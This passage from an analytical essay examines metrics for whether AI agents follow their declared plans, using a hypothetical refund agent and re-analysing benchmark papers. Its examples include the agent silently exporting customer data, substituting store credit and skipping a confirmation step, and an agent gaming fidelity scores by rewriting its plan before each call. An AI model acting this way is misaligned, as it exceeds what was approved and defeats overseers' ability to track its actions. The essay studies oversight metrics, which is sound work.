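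Agents also often make extra calls to recover from a failure. A retry of a planned call should count as announced, but restarting the payment server so that get_charges will work is a new kind of action, even though the agent did it to carry out P2. Someone who had approved the plan would probably want to know about the restart, so it should count as unannounced and be labelled as part of a recovery.

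A sensible action can also be unannounced. Liu and colleagues' example is a programming agent that opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes, after validating its patch. Their phase-level metric penalises actions outside the plan's phases, although they say such actions are not necessarily bad. In the auditing system in *Least-Privilege Auditing*, GPT-5.2 reviews flagged calls using the user's objective, the plan and the earlier calls, and may allow a call that was a necessary step toward the objective. That is a good rule for deciding whether to block a call. For measuring fidelity, however, a necessary call that the plan did not mention still counts as unannounced, because the question is whether a reader could tell from the plan what would happen.

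### Judging a substitution

To call P4 a substituted step, the evaluator must judge that the store credit served the same purpose as the refund. Without that judgement, the alignment contains one skipped step, P4, and one unannounced call, a5.

One way to identify a substitute is to check whether carrying out the planned step afterwards would be redundant. If the plan called for a refund and the agent issued store credit, the store credit is a substitute because adding the refund would compensate the customer twice. Exporting the customer's record is not a substitute, since a refund afterwards would not duplicate it.

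Some steps are harder to classify because their wording includes both a means and an end. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an agent planned to use its search agent to locate a report on climate change, but instead tried to open a hard-coded filename without finding the file first. The agent skipped the step if its purpose was to discover where the report was, but attempted a poor substitute if the purpose was to obtain the report's text. Careful evaluators could disagree about the purpose, so they should write down which one they assumed.

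They must also decide how much credit a substitution earns. With half credit, coverage becomes (c + s/2)/n and the announced share becomes (g + r/2)/m. The refund run then has these results:

| Treatment of P4 and a5 | Skipped | Unannounced | Substituted | Coverage | Announced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgement of purpose | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Substitution, no credit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
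| Substitution, half credit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Substitution, full credit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The first two rows have the same rates, so an evaluator who gives no credit for substituted steps can publish coverage and the announced share without settling arguments about purpose, which then affect only the counts. Half credit is a convenient compromise, but there is no reason to count issuing store credit as half of issuing a refund. It also gives an agent that replaced two steps the same coverage as one that carried out one of them and skipped the other.

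*Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) proposes graded penalties for business processes, so that a small breach of a limit is penalized less than a large one. This works for quantities, so an agent that refunded $48 when its plan specified $50 could receive a small penalty. According to the paper, severity is less straightforward for the activities themselves, which people usually either carry out or skip. For example, there is no obvious scale on which to place store credit between a refund and nothing.

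### Weighting by consequence

Because a4 and a7 count equally, an agent that exported a customer's record on every task would have the same announced share as one that did some harmless tidying instead. The score would therefore mislead anyone using it to decide which agent to trust with customer data, which is the best argument for giving consequential calls more weight.

Several published schemes grade agents' actions by risk, reversibility or side effects, but none seems to weight a plan's skipped, unannounced and substituted steps. *Least-Privilege Auditing* comes closest, but it only sorts calls into those to audit and those to let through.

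*Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's risk partly by the tools it can use, and an evaluator could borrow its weights: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading from an external service, 2.5 for a reversible write and 5 for an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer. In the refund trace, suppose we treat the email and the export as irreversible, and the store credit and the closed ticket as reversible. The calls that carried out planned steps then weigh 6.5 out of 16.5, and the announced share falls from 0.57 to 0.39. If we instead treat the export as a read of internal data, they weigh 6.5 out of 12 and the share is 0.54, so nearly all of the drop depends on how we classify the export.

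Adding up weights creates another problem, because ten unplanned reads at 0.5 each would count as much as one unplanned wire transfer. *Recursive Governance* similarly warns that a simple sum could give a read-only indexing agent a high risk rating just because it has dozens of tools. Dividing by the length of the run causes the opposite problem, because a serious violation counts for less when the run is longer. *GroundEval* (2026) multiplies a run's score by (1 − v)², where v is the number of rule violations divided by the number of tool calls. One forbidden export would multiply the score by 0.73 in a run of seven calls, but by 0.97 in a run of 70.

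*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses ordered levels of severity instead. An action's level depends on whether the environment offers a way to undo it, whether its effects reach beyond the user's own objects, and whether it gives another party lasting access or expands what somebody can do. An evaluator could report the highest level among the unannounced calls, so that many harmless reads would never rank as high as one disclosure. The level should depend on the particular call as well as the tool. Exporting a test account is less serious than exporting a real customer's record, though both use export_customer_record. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents respond to risk, varies conditions such as scope, oversight and reversibility while keeping the agent's steps the same.

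None of these schemes can grade P3, because they grade actions and the agent took no action at that step. The evaluator would have to grade the step by what it protected, which was the customer's choice about the money. Process mining offers no standard weights either. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020) gives every deviation a weight of 1.

A more basic objection is that if the plan had included the export, a weighted score would reward the agent for carrying it out, even though the customer's data would be just as exposed. A weighted fidelity score is therefore a poor measure of harm, and it no longer measures only whether the agent did what it said.

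It seems better to leave the counts unweighted and list each deviation's severity beside them. The data that Jia and colleagues used would allow this, because experts had labelled the impact of every error in the test traces as low (57), medium (95) or high (129). An evaluator could report how many plan-adherence errors fall under each label without combining them into one number.

### When the agent revises its plan

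If the agent writes several versions of its plan, the evaluator can compare the whole trace with the first version, or compare each call with the latest version written before that call.

Like Oota and colleagues, Jia and colleagues compare the agent's actions with the plan in force at the time. Their judge records departures from the initial plan up to the first revision, then compares later actions with each new version in turn.

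An agent that revises its plan may also withdraw a step, by leaving it out of a later version before carrying it out. Withdrawn steps don't count toward coverage of the plan in force. Suppose the refund agent, after fetching the charges, had written a new plan for the rest of the task: issue store credit, then email a confirmation. Suppose it had then made the same calls as before.

| | Compared with the first plan | Compared with the plan in force |
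|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Announced share | 4/7 = 0.57 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Skipped | P3 | None |
| Substituted | P4 | None |
| Unannounced | a4, a7 | a4, a7 |

Both columns are correct, but they suit different readers. A manager who approved the first plan and didn't see the new one needs the first column. A colleague who read the new plan during the run needs the second, because they were misled only about the export and the closed ticket. Comparing every step with the first plan would also penalize an agent for reacting sensibly to a failed search.

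The evaluator should therefore report both, along with the changes between versions. Here, the agent withdrew P3 and replaced the refund with store credit after a3. It would also help to report whether anyone approved the new version, since approval of the original plan does not really bind an agent that can drop a safeguard by announcing it.

The number of plan versions is a poor substitute for a list of changes, because a new version may not change anything. In one example error from Jia and colleagues, an agent did not execute the first two steps of its plan and then wrote an "updated" plan identical to the old one. A message about store credit counts as a revision only if the agent wrote it before a5, and as an explanation if the agent wrote it afterwards.

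### Rewriting the plan before every action

Comparing calls with the plan in force has a serious weakness. Suppose an agent writes a new plan just before each call, and the first step of each plan names that call. Every call then carries out a step of the plan in force, so the announced share is m/m = 1.00. The agent withdraws all the later steps each time it writes a new plan, so it never skips any and coverage is also 1.00.

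This holds for any trace. The refund agent could write "export the customer's record" immediately before a4 and "issue store credit" immediately before a5, and drop P3 between versions without saying so. Its fidelity would be perfect. An agent that issued the refund properly would get the same score, so the score couldn't be used to tell which agent had kept to its original plan.

Oota and colleagues report results that may partly reflect this. Their sequential executor carries out one step, observes the result and may revise the rest of the plan. On ALFWorld, all three models completed every planned unit, for an adherence of 1.000, yet they succeeded in only 55% to 66% of the tasks. The results on SWE-bench Verified were as follows:

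| Model | Executor | Planned units | Completed units | Adherence | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed plan | 4.79 | 1.41 | 0.297 | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Sequential | 3.77 | 3.77 | 1.000 | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | Fixed plan | 5.49 | 1.70 | 0.311 | 30.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | Sequential | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.000 | 23.9% |

Adherence more than tripled for both models, while the share of bugs fixed barely rose for one and fell for the other. Oota and colleagues attribute the ALFWorld result to short plans. Plan length seems unlikely to explain all of the difference on SWE-bench, where the fixed plans were only one or two units longer. Another possible explanation, inferred from the figures, is that an executor allowed to rewrite its remaining steps drops those it would not have completed. This would raise adherence without making the executor follow plans more reliably. Revision does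 not guarantee a perfect score, since the sequential executor's adherence on Mind2Web was about 0.80 with the same two models.

One remedy is to count a call as announced only if it appeared in the plan in force two calls earlier or, for calls near the start, in the first plan. An agent that rewrote its plan before every call would then get no credit for actions it added just before taking them. In the revised refund run, the agent announced the store credit only one call before a5, so a5 would no longer count as announced, and the announced share would fall from 0.71 to 0.57.

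The right amount of notice depends on who relies on the plan. Notice of two calls may last less than a second, which is too short for a manager who wants the chance to object. The search agent that Jia and colleagues studied writes a new plan after at most four tool calls, so even perfect adherence would show only that it can predict up to four actions ahead.

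## Testing whether declared plans are carried out in order

Coverage and announced share do not depend on the order of an agent's actions. If the refund agent issued the refund first and asked the customer to confirm afterwards, both rates could still be perfect, even though the question would come too late to protect anyone. Oota and colleagues tested order directly, using plans that the agents wrote themselves.

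### Models, tasks and conditions

They ran DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 on four benchmarks: 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 204 tasks on the simulated websites of WebArena. They repeated most of the runs with three random seeds. Each model wrote and carried out its own plans, with the same sampling settings in every condition.

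In *ALFWorld*'s household tasks, the agent doesn't know at the start where the objects are, so a plan that names a specific location, such as a countertop, is partly a guess.

Oota and colleagues compared a ReAct loop with no plan, the same loop with a plan in context, and enforced execution, in which a separate program hands the model its planned steps in an order that depends on the type of plan:

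- A fixed plan is a list of steps that the program works through without any revision.
- A sequential plan is also a list, but the model may revise the remaining steps after seeing the result of each one.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, and then into smaller steps that the program hands to workers.
- A search plan is a set of up to four competing plans. The program tries each of them from a fresh start, and a language-model judge picks the best attempt.

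Oota and colleagues let the model choose the type of plan for each task. They also ran every type of plan on every task.

### How the verifier works

The verifier is a rule-based program that returns pass or fail for a whole run. It removes text that names no action, then uses rules written for each benchmark to decide which actions could match each remaining step. A run passes only if the verifier can match every scorable step, in the declared order. Other actions may come between the matched ones.

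In symbols, a plan has scorable steps p₁ to pₙ and a trace has actions a₁ to aₘ. The run passes if there are positions i₁ < i₂ < … < iₙ such that the action at position iₖ matches step pₖ for every k. Dynamic programming can check this with a table like the one for alignments, but each cell holds the largest number of steps matched so far instead of the lowest penalty. The run passes if the last cell equals n.

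A simpler program could match each step to the earliest acceptable action after the previous match. It would reach the same verdict as dynamic programming, as long as every match is a plain yes or no. Dynamic programming helps when a run fails, because the simpler program can get stuck on one missing step and undercount the steps the agent carried out.

The plan for moving two pillows to a sofa shows how a run passes. Without its two unscorable lines about locating a pillow, it has eight steps, which match eight of the twelve actions in the trace:

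| Planned step | Matching action |
|---|---|
| Go to the first pillow's location | 2: go to armchair 1 |
| Take the pillow | 3: take pillow 1 from armchair 1 |
| Go to the sofa | 6: go to sofa 1 |
| Put the pillow on the sofa | 7: put pillow 1 on sofa 1 |
| Go to the second pillow's location | 9: go to armchair 1 |
| Take the second pillow | 10: take pillow 2 from armchair 1 |
| Go to the sofa | 11: go to sofa 1 |
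| Put the second pillow on the sofa | 12: move pillow 2 to sofa 1 |

The run passes despite four unmatched actions: an early visit to the sofa, a first attempt to take the second pillow, an inventory check, and a repeat of action 7 in different words. Unmatched actions don't affect the verdict, however many there are.

If the agent could carry both pillows at once, though, it could move them from the armchair to the sofa in one trip. It would finish the task sooner, but the verifier, which cannot distinguish a sensible shortcut from a dropped step, would fail the run because the agent never returned to the armchair as planned.

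A run also fails if it misses only the end of the plan. The household plan for heating a tomato and throwing it away has a branch for a tomato on the countertop: go to the countertop, take the tomato, go to the microwave, heat the tomato, go to the garbage can and put the tomato in it. In the published trace, the agent carries out the first four steps in order. It then opens, closes and examines things around the microwave until the trace ends, without reaching the garbage can. If that branch were the whole plan, this run would fail, just as it would if the agent had done nothing.

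A graded measure would separate those two runs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) defines divergence as 1 − LCS/|P|, where |P| is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log. If we apply this to the matched household steps, the divergence is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 for the tomato run and 1 for the idle run.

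Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, and could compute divergence for 2,646 of them. They reduced every planned step and tool call to one of six types, such as reading, writing or executing, so a plan to edit one file matches an edit to any other file. The sessions with a log average 65 tool calls, so a short plan to read, write and then execute would match almost any of them. Their measure gives partial credit but compares actions only by type, while the verifier's rules also compare their targets.

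### How often agents kept the order

Most runs failed when the plan was only in context. The table below gives Oota and colleagues' pass rates by type of plan, with the number of plans of each type per seed in parentheses. The last column is the published figure for Gemma-4 on SWE-bench Verified and an approximate average, weighted by those numbers, for the rest.

| Benchmark | Model | Sequential | Fixed | Hierarchical | All plans |
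|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 30.5% (107) | 0% (2) | 11.4% (5) | 28% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 30.5% (89) | – | 4.6% (28) | 24% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 49.4% (36) | – | 0.8% (41) | 24% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 56.6% (808) | 29.0% (363) | 14.5% (104) | 45% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 51.0% (678) | 25.8% (64) | 17.3% (481) | 36% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 69.8% (182) | 15.1% (8) | 22.6% (1,047) | 28% |
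| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 23.0% (198) | 29.6% (229) | 17.3% (13) | 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 21.4% (201) | 28.2% (186) | 14.5% (30) | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4 | – | – | – | 12.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for these three benchmarks, which leaves out the 12.1% for Gemma-4 in the main results table. For WebArena, the text gives pass rates of 65.6% to 69.1% but the table gives different values, so it is safest to conclude only that agents followed the planned order more often there. WebArena plans were short, and pass rates fell as plans grew longer.

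The overall rates in the last column are a poor way to compare models because the models wrote different types of plan. On Mind2Web, Gemma-4 has the lowest overall rate of the three models but the highest rate for sequential plans. It usually wrote hierarchical plans, which agents rarely carried out in full and in order, while DeepSeek-V4 mostly wrote sequential ones. Gemma-4's low overall rate might therefore reflect more ambitious plans rather than less faithful execution.

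Some runs are also missing, as Gemma-4's plans on ALFWorld total only about 77 per seed, out of 134 tasks. Much of the gap may come from excluding runs with nothing to score or match. If those runs had vague plans, the rates describe only the plans that were specific enough to check.

A failed run does not always mean that the agent violated a commitment, because the verifier requires every step of the declared plan even if the plan is sequential and the agent was free to change the remaining steps. Most of the ALFWorld plans from DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 were sequential, so this requirement could affect many of the failures.

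### Why the enforced runs have no score

Oota and colleagues do not apply the verifier to the enforced runs. They argue that these runs necessarily keep the declared structure because a program dispatches the steps in order and logs each one. In one example, the log shows that the program dispatched all 13 steps of a hierarchical plan in the prescribed order.

But the model may not carry out a step that the program dispatches. The prompts for the fixed-plan executor on ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified describe each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell the model to ignore it if it does not match what the task needs. The hierarchical workers and the search executor receive similar instructions. If the program dispatched "go to the countertop" and the model went to the fridge instead, the dispatch log would still list the steps in the planned order.

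The completion figures suggest that the difference matters. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its fixed plan in only 58.7% of enforced runs. We don't know how many enforced runs would have passed the verifier, which accepts failed attempts as well as completed steps, but it would be wrong to compare the 28% for plans in context with an assumed 100% for enforced execution. Running the same verifier on the actions from both conditions would give a fair comparison, and the hand-written rules needed for this already exist.

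### The check against human judgement

To check the verifier's verdicts, Oota and colleagues had two people independently judge 100 plan-in-context runs from ALFWorld. The runs came from all three models and covered the verifier's different outcomes. For each run, the annotators decided whether the agent had preserved the structure of its plan.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| First person and second person | 0.35 |
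| Verifier and first person | 0.31 |
| Verifier and second person | 0.34 |

The two annotators gave the same answer for 71 of the 100 runs, but their kappa was only 0.35 because two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so these figures imply a chance agreement of about 55%. The annotators therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance.

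Oota and colleagues emphasize that the verifier disagrees with each person about as much as the two people disagree with each other. On this reading, the verifier is as good as a human annotator, and also cheaper and perfectly repeatable. If every run has a right answer, and all three judges make their mistakes independently and pass about the same share of runs, then the kappa between two judges is roughly the product of their correlations with the right answer. Each person's correlation would be √0.35, or 0.59, and the verifier's would be between 0.52 and 0.57. The verifier would therefore be nearly as accurate as a person, though neither would be very accurate.

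The other reading is that many runs have no right answer, because "preserved the structure of the plan" is not well defined. One careful person could easily pass the pillow run because every step appears in order, while another could fail it because the agent tried to pick up the second pillow before delivering the first. They could also disagree about whether searching three countertops carries out "go to countertop", or whether an agent may drop a step that has become unnecessary. If this reading is right, a better verifier would not help until somebody settled those questions.

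The second reading seems closer to the truth for at least part of the disagreement, because ALFWorld's short traces and small set of commands leave little for an attentive annotator to overlook. If annotators were mostly making mistakes, they should agree more after a second look at the disputed runs. If they were using different standards, written rules for retries, shortcuts and revisions should raise the kappa, and asking about each step separately would show which rule mattered most.

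A hundred runs is also a small sample. By the usual approximation, the margin of error on a kappa of 0.35 is about plus or minus 0.2, so the three values in the table are statistically indistinguishable. The human kappa was 0.42 for Gemma-4's runs, 0.37 for DeepSeek-V4's and 0.19 for Qwen3.6's, but only 18 of the runs came from Qwen3.6. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the verifier is too strict or too lenient on average, so the 28% on ALFWorld could be much too high or much too low.

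The check does not cover the other benchmarks, which each have their own matching rules. It offers little support for the figures on SWE-bench Verified, where the agents' shell commands are harder to match.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich were stricter about a similar result. They used a language model to decide whether the log supported an agent's claims about its work, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model and the hand coding agreed on 55 (a kappa of about 0.19), and they drew no conclusions from that measure. They kept their method for extracting plan steps because its F1 score against hand coding was 0.814, above the 0.75 threshold they had set in advance. Oota and colleagues compare their verifier with human agreement instead of a fixed threshold, so a vague question makes the test easier to pass.

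### Does enforcing the plan improve success?

Enforcing a plan often produced much better results than putting one in context. The table shows the share of tasks completed or, for SWE-bench Verified, bugs fixed. The last column gives the best result among the four types of enforced plan.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan in context | Enforced fixed plan | Best enforced type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
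| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 5.2% (search) |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 5.1% | 4.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% (fixed) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
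| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 57.7% (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 31.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |

Adding a plan to the context changed success by only −2.4 to +4.4 percentage points. Oota and colleagues conclude that a plan helps when the executor is built around the plan's structure. In their main comparison, DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%.

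That rise may not be due to fidelity, because the best enforced type also differs from a plan in context in other ways. The enforced fixed plan is a cleaner comparison because it adds neither revision nor extra attempts. For DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, it accounts for only 7.6 of the 43.8 points. On WebArena, the same model did 10 points worse with an enforced fixed plan than with a plan in context. Gemma-4 made large gains on three benchmarks, most of all on ALFWorld, where it had completed few tasks in the ReAct loop. A weak agent may benefit from receiving one small instruction at a time even if it doesn't follow the plan closely.

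Search also benefits from repeated attempts: it tried an average of 3.35 plans per task, resetting the environment each time. To see how much this helped, Oota and colleagues ran the no-plan agent three times on each task and had the same kind of judge choose the best run. They also counted how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the success rate a perfect judge would have achieved.

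| Benchmark | Model | One run, no plan | Three runs, judge chooses | Three runs, perfect choice | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
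| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |

Repeated attempts cannot explain DeepSeek-V4's result on ALFWorld, where search beats a perfect choice among three ordinary runs by more than 30 points. They explain about half of Qwen3.6's gain there. On SWE-bench Verified, three ordinary runs with a judge did slightly better than search for both models. The rest of search's advantage may come from trying deliberately different plans, which is little evidence of whether the agent followed any one of them. A shop's support agent could not use this method because it can't reset the customer's account between refunds.

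Repetition also complicates the results on choosing a type of plan. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the type for each ALFWorld task, it succeeded in 72.1% of them, well below the 91.8% from always using search. Picking, with hindsight, whichever of the four types worked on each task would give 95.3%. But three attempts with search solved 97.8% of the tasks at least once, so the 95.3% may reflect repeated attempts rather than room for better choices. Oota and colleagues also shuffled each model's choices among the tasks. The models favoured some types of plan, but their real choices did not beat the shuffled ones by more than chance would produce, so there was no reliable sign that they fitted the type to the task.

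Hierarchical execution does not rely on repeated attempts, but it calls the model more often and generally uses more text than either ReAct condition. Oota and colleagues point out that the volume of text alone does not explain success, since search used less text than hierarchical execution on ALFWorld and did better with DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6. This is evidence against the idea that more computation always helps, but it does not show that following the plan helped. On SWE-bench Verified, hierarchical execution gave DeepSeek-V4 its best result, fixing 44.2% of the bugs. The model completed its whole plan in only 0.5% of those runs, so nearly all of the successful fixes must have come from runs that left part of the plan undone.

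## How the level of detail in a plan distorts its score

A fidelity score depends partly on a plan's granularity, which is how finely the plan divides the work into steps. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans for SWE-bench Verified averaged 13.65 steps, so the model was unlikely to complete every step of a plan. It would probably have completed its plans far more often if they had described the same work in three steps.

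### Three plans for the same trace

To isolate the effect of detail, suppose the agent in the refund example makes the same seven calls but its plan lists only two steps, "look into the charge" and "resolve it and tell the customer". The agent looked up the orders and charges, issued store credit and sent an email, so a judge would probably accept that it carried out both steps. Coverage would then be 2/2 = 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the original five-step plan.

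Now suppose the agent declares ten narrow steps:

| Narrow step | In the trace |
|---|---|
| Get the orders | a1 |
| Get the charges on the first order | a2 |
| Get the charges on the second order | a3 |
| Compare the amounts | Leaves no call |
| Compare the dates | Leaves no call |
| Find the customer's preferred contact channel | Skipped |
| Ask for confirmation | Skipped |
| Refund the duplicate charge | Substituted by a5 |
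| Check that the refund posted | Skipped |
| Email a confirmation | a6 |

The agent carried out four of the ten steps, so its coverage is 0.40. Excluding the two comparisons, which no trace could confirm, raises it to 4/8 = 0.50.

The broad plan also makes the export of the customer's record harder to detect. A judge could reasonably count the export as part of looking into the charge, and closing the ticket as part of resolving the complaint. Every call then matches a planned step, so the announced share is 1.00. No step in the five-step plan plausibly includes an export. With the ten-step plan, a lenient judge might match the export to the step for finding the preferred contact channel if the record contains contact details. Narrow steps usually make unannounced calls easier to spot, but each added step is another chance for a false match.

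The bias can also lower the score of a less detailed plan. The alignments described earlier pair each step with a single call, so the two-step plan leaves five of the seven calls unpaired. Its fitness, which is 1 minus the cost divided by the worst-case cost, is 1 − 5/9 ≈ 0.44.

| Plan | Coverage | Announced share | Fitness with one call per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two broad steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
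| Five original steps | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Ten narrow steps, eight of them scorable | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The broadest plan has the highest coverage, and the narrowest has the highest fitness. If each broad step could match several calls, the fitness of the two-step plan would rise from 0.44 to 1.00. An evaluator therefore can't predict which plans will score well on a metric without knowing how many calls a step can match.

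Coverage also depends on which work the plan describes in more detail. If the agent had split only P2, which it completed, into one step for each order's charges, it would have carried out four of six steps, for a coverage of 0.67. If it had instead kept P2 whole and added two steps that it didn't carry out, the contact-channel step and the check that the refund posted, it would have carried out three of seven, or 0.43, even though this second plan is only one step longer than the first.

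### Why narrow plans tend to score lower

A narrow step rules out some reasonable ways of acting that a broad step would allow. In an example from Aghzal and colleagues, the human plan for a shopping task has the step "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list." The model's plan has the agent find the highest rated activity, open its details page, and click a button there to save it. An agent that saved the activity directly from the list of results would satisfy the human step but miss part of the model's plan.

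Models seem to divide their plans into narrower steps than people do. In that study, human plans averaged 3.04 steps, the models' prose plans averaged 5.51, and plans in PDDL, the formal planning language, averaged 4.39. The same trace would therefore often score differently against a person's plan than against a model's plan for the same task.

Each added step gives an agent another chance to fail, but adding steps doesn't by itself lower expected coverage. If an agent carries out each step with a probability of 0.8, its expected coverage is 0.8 whether the plan has three steps or thirty. Expected coverage falls only if the added steps are harder to carry out, or easier to omit, than the others. They often are, because detailed plans tend to include checks and confirmations that an agent can leave out without affecting the result. A strict judge, such as the one Jia and colleagues designed,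 would penalize each of those omissions.

All-or-nothing scores fall as plans get longer. If an agent carries out each step with probability q, independently of the others, it completes an n-step plan with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.8, that probability is 0.51 for three steps, 0.33 for five and 0.11 for ten. The agent would score nearly five times as high with the three-step plan as with the ten-step plan, even though its reliability at each step is the same.

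A limit on the agent's actions can also cut off a long plan. Oota and colleagues set a limit of 24 actions. If each planned step took three actions, the agent could carry out at most eight steps, which is enough for a five-step plan but would cap coverage of a 13-step plan at 0.62. This wouldn't happen if a longer plan only divided the same work into smaller steps, because each step would need fewer actions, but longer plans may also add work. In the comparison by Aghzal and colleagues, the human plans averaged 7.08 actions and the models' prose plans 11.94, a little over two actions per planned step in both cases.

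Finally, a narrow plan can commit the agent to details it can't know yet. In an unfamiliar kitchen, "find the mug" is a safe plan, but "take the mug from the countertop" is a guess. Paglieri and colleagues use "plan drift" to mean that a plan becomes less useful as the agent acts and its surroundings change. They had Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at fixed intervals in Crafter and in a game where it searched a graph it could only partly see. In both, the best interval was between planning at every step and never planning. When an agent plans at such intervals, the later steps of each plan rely on older information, and the more detail those steps specify, the more likely they are to be wrong.

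### Pass rates by plan length

The study by Oota and colleagues is a good test of these effects because it reports how often agents kept the declared order for plans of different lengths. Pass rates dropped steeply as plans got longer. For Gemma-4 on ALFWorld, they fell from 91.7% for plans with fewer than four steps to 49.6% for four or five steps and 4.8% for six or seven. Oota and colleagues conclude that agents given a plan only as context deviate from it more as it gets longer.

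However, the paper's verifier passes a run only if it can match every scorable step in order, so pass rates would fall as plans get longer even if agents were equally reliable at each step. To correct for this, we took the nth root of each pass rate, where n is the number of steps, which gives the per-step rate that would produce it. The results are in parentheses below and do not appear in the paper. We assumed that every plan in a group had the group's middle length (4.5, 6.5 or 9 steps).

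| Benchmark | Model | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.7% (0.80) | 21.4% (0.79) | 0% (–) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 36.5% (0.80) | 9.5% (0.70) | 1.2% (0.61) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 49.6% (0.86) | 4.8% (0.63) | 0% (–) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 39.2% (0.81) | 31.2% (0.84) | 10.0% (0.77) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 31.5% (0.77) | 17.9% (0.77) | 8.6% (0.76) |
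| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 24.8% (0.73) | 13.4% (0.73) | 12.7% (0.80) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.6% (0.74) | 15.5% (0.75) | 21.2% (0.84) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 22.3% (0.72) | 13.6% (0.74) | 5.9% (0.73) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4 | 13.3% (0.64) | 4.1% (0.61) | 5.6% (0.73) |

(The table omits WebArena because the paper's text and tables disagree about it. The dashes mark pass rates of 0%, which are hard to interpret because even a per-step rate of 0.6 would produce only about one pass in a hundred plans of nine steps.)

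On Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, the per-step rates are roughly flat or slightly higher for longer plans. Qwen3.6's pass rate on Mind2Web falls from 31.5% to 8.6% for longer plans, but its implied per-step rate hardly changes. Requiring more steps to match would therefore account for most of the decline on these two benchmarks, even if agents were no more likely to abandon long plans.

Two of the models show a different pattern on ALFWorld. The implied rate for Qwen3.6 falls from 0.80 to 0.61, and the rate for Gemma-4 drops sharply between the first two groups. This might be because longer plans have room for more guesses about where objects are. Harder tasks may also get longer plans. Expert demonstrations on ALFWorld average 3.78 steps for examining an object under a lamp and 8.65 for putting two objects in place. If the models also wrote their longest plans for two-object tasks, the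 lower per-step rate might reflect task difficulty rather than plan detail.

The per-step rates are rough. Some groups are small or variable, and the 21.2% for DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench Verified has a standard deviation of 12.1 points across seeds. The rates are also calculated as if all runs in a group were equally reliable. If some agents' runs follow the plan closely and others hardly at all, the reliable runs make up a growing share of the passes as plans get longer, which raises the implied rate. The implied rate could therefore stay flat even if the true rate declined modestly.

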